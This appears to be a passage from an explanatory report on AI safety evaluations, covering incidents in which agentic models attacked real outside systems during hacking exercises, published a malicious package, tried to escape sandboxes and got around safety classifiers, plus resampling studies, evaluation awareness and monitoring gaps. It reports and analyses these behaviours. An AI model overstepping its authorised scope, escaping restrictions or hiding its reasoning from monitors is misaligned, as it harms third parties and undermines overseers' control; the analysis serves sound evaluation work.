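The rates are 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Wilson intervals of about 11% to 35% and 1% to 15% if the runs are treated as independent. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable material that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The nine runs therefore provide less evidence than nine separate incidents would, and the true uncertainty is wider than these intervals.

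The programmer Simon Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. These conditions made the attacks possible but don't fully explain them, since 44 runs of other models produced no attacks, although some of those models may have lacked the necessary skill.

A faulty prompt also contributed in some runs by leading the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. However, agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI concludes that the behaviour is possible but says it can't yet estimate how likely it is in other settings.

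### Four incidents and a revised explanation

Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. They occurred in seven runs of hacking exercises built by an external partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with it. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

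Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated that misbehaviour could be this severe. None of them included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had often written that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real systems by mistake. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies continuing.

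Much of the new evidence came from *resampling*. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, sometimes after editing what it has seen, and record what it does next. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Resampling gave these results:

| Change to the transcript | Only read data | Took more intrusive action | Total acting against the target |
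|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Evidence that the target was a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, but the notice forbidding access cut the odds that it would act against the company by a factor of about seven. Opus 4.7 was therefore sensitive to whether it had permission. Mythos 5, by contrast, stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous, and clearer signs short of that barely changed its actions. The two models would need different safeguards, even though a count of break-ins would put them in the same category.

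Resampling also changed the interpretation of an apparently reassuring case. An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original transcript showed only that the model could stop, though an evaluator might have concluded from it that the model stops when it knows it could do real harm.

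These percentages apply only after a model has reached that point in a long task, so they don't show how often it would get there. Anthropic also searched for other incidents. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but didn't cover a set with internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found all four again and nothing else as serious.

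A useful failure rate would be the four incidents divided by the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task, unintended internet access and no permitted way to finish. Most of the 481 million transcripts scanned gave the model no comparable opportunity, so their total is the wrong denominator. The wide scan still makes it less likely that many similar incidents went unnoticed.

### What the new tests measure

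Anthropic then built simulated scenarios based on the incidents. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another set of tasks, in ordinary software work, couldn't be completed without probing or breaking out of a *sandbox*, the restricted environment in which the model works. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the first scenario or tried to leave the sandbox in the second:

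| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic says Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Eight models are too few to show that the behaviours are unrelated in general, but these results don't support the idea that a single trait of recklessness explains both. In a third scenario, modelled on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, all eight models scored 0%, so it didn't distinguish between them.

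Scores on a test of biased reasoning don't explain the differences either. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored somewhat higher, yet they took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often as Mythos 5. The older models may have been less able to carry out the harmful actions, or the bias may matter only when combined with something else.

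The absolute rates are also hard to interpret, because the auditor model tried to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible in this way. Anthropic is cautious about using these tests to rank its models precisely.

The new tests did help to reassess an earlier decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't finish. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable.

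Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a broader set of alignment tasks. This copy averaged about 2.8 on the biased reasoning test, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the original tasks was a mistake. The earlier tests had detected a small difference between the two versions, but they included too little of the relevant behaviour to show why the difference mattered.

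### A risk rating that rose while scores improved

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report its test results and known risks. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 5 as "very low" in the model's *System Card* (2026), though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic based this on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which had the same rating, and on its alignment properties being no more concerning.

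The evidence included an audit with about 3,200 sessions per model, based on about 1,600 scenarios. Opus 5 had Anthropic's best overall alignment scores so far and used tools much less recklessly than earlier models, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5.

By September 1, the risk rating had risen to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests. On the audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 had been given a lower risk rating.

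The score is consistent with the higher rating because the score describes how a model behaved in the audit, while the rating also depends on how far Anthropic trusts the audit to predict behaviour elsewhere. The incidents reduced that trust. Anthropic had already raised the rating in its August risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models, so the higher rating presumably applies to Opus 5, even though Opus 5 wasn't involved in the incidents.

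The ratings have become less favourable in small steps. Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" and the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Ratings in words are hard to check against events, because "very low" could mean one serious incident in 1,000 years of use or one in 20 years. If Anthropic gave a number, outsiders could eventually test it.

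The rating also concerns catastrophic outcomes, and the incidents were narrower than that. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond the task they were given. An evaluator can believe, without contradiction, that a model sometimes breaks into systems to finish an exercise and that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Models that think they are being tested

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test. In 2025, OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The rate has not risen with every new model. Opus 5 made such statements less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic says the reasons are unclear.

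A lower count could mean that the model suspects it is being tested less often, or that it mentions the suspicion less often. Anthropic's analysis of Opus 5's internal activity found cases in which the model seemed to take account of a grader without writing about one. The written count is therefore closer to a lower limit on how often the model suspects a test than to an estimate.

How often a model writes that it suspects a test may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If such a model wrote about suspecting a test less often, that would be weak evidence that it can't recognise tests.

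In the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, and apparently treated this as a reason to continue. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite problem, that models will behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 may have made this mistake because many training environments are simulations, which may bias a model that is unsure towards thinking it is in one.

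The same pattern appeared in the simulated hacking exercise. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it wrote that the systems were real but that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said the environment was simulated.

The models were right that the people were simulated, which makes the result ambiguous. A model that harms simulated people because it correctly recognises them as simulated might leave real people alone, so the test would overstate the danger. A model that too readily concludes that people are simulated would be dangerous in real use. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator has to measure how often the model mistakes a real environment for a simulated one, as well as how often it recognises a test.

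Even that may not be enough, because "Does the model think this is a test?" covers at least two beliefs, whether the systems are real and whether the model has permission to attack them. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident never described its environment as simulated, but it mostly treated outside machines as part of the exercise.

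### Tests built from real tasks

Making tests more like real use leaves a model fewer cues for telling the two apart. For Opus 5's audit, Anthropic used real isolated computers, copies of its own code and scenarios that continued sessions from internal use. It started 163 scenarios from real sessions that had offered especially good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. These scenarios are useful for finding failures, but Anthropic chose the sessions because they were unusual, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary work.

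OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra comes closer to sampling ordinary work. It used more than 54,000 tasks from employees' use of Codex, the company's programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

The large number of tasks makes rare behaviour easier to detect. By the 3/n rule given earlier, 54,000 independent tasks without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 18,000, though only for similar tasks by similar users. OpenAI's employees may give the model different tasks than its customers do, and may notice problems sooner.

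The comparison between Astra and Sol also depends on the monitor that raised the flags. If it relies on the models' written reasoning, Astra could receive fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, which makes a real improvement more plausible. Repeating the comparison with a monitor that is given only the models' actions would help separate the two explanations.

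In monitoring of actual use, a low rate of misbehaviour per completion (a single response) can mean a much higher rate per session. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a long session can contain thousands of completions. If every session had 1,000 completions and each affected session contained one such attempt, a rate of 0.01% would mean that one session in ten was affected. The true share could be far smaller, because sessions vary in length and attempts may cluster in a few of them.

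Monitoring can also miss differences that appear under pressure. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 circumvented restrictions about equally often in internal use, but in the simulated software tasks they tried to leave the sandbox in 15% and 59% of runs, respectively. Both findings can be correct if ordinary work rarely makes a task impossible. The internal-use comparison is more relevant to routine office work, and the simulated one to difficult tasks with few safeguards.

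A developer would have to publish an expected rate before release, then measure the actual rate with the same monitor, to check whether tests built from real tasks predict later behaviour. OpenAI now monitors Astra's tool use among customers as well as staff, and this data could support such a comparison. The comparison would be most informative if OpenAI reported long sessions separately, because its earlier tests had failed there.
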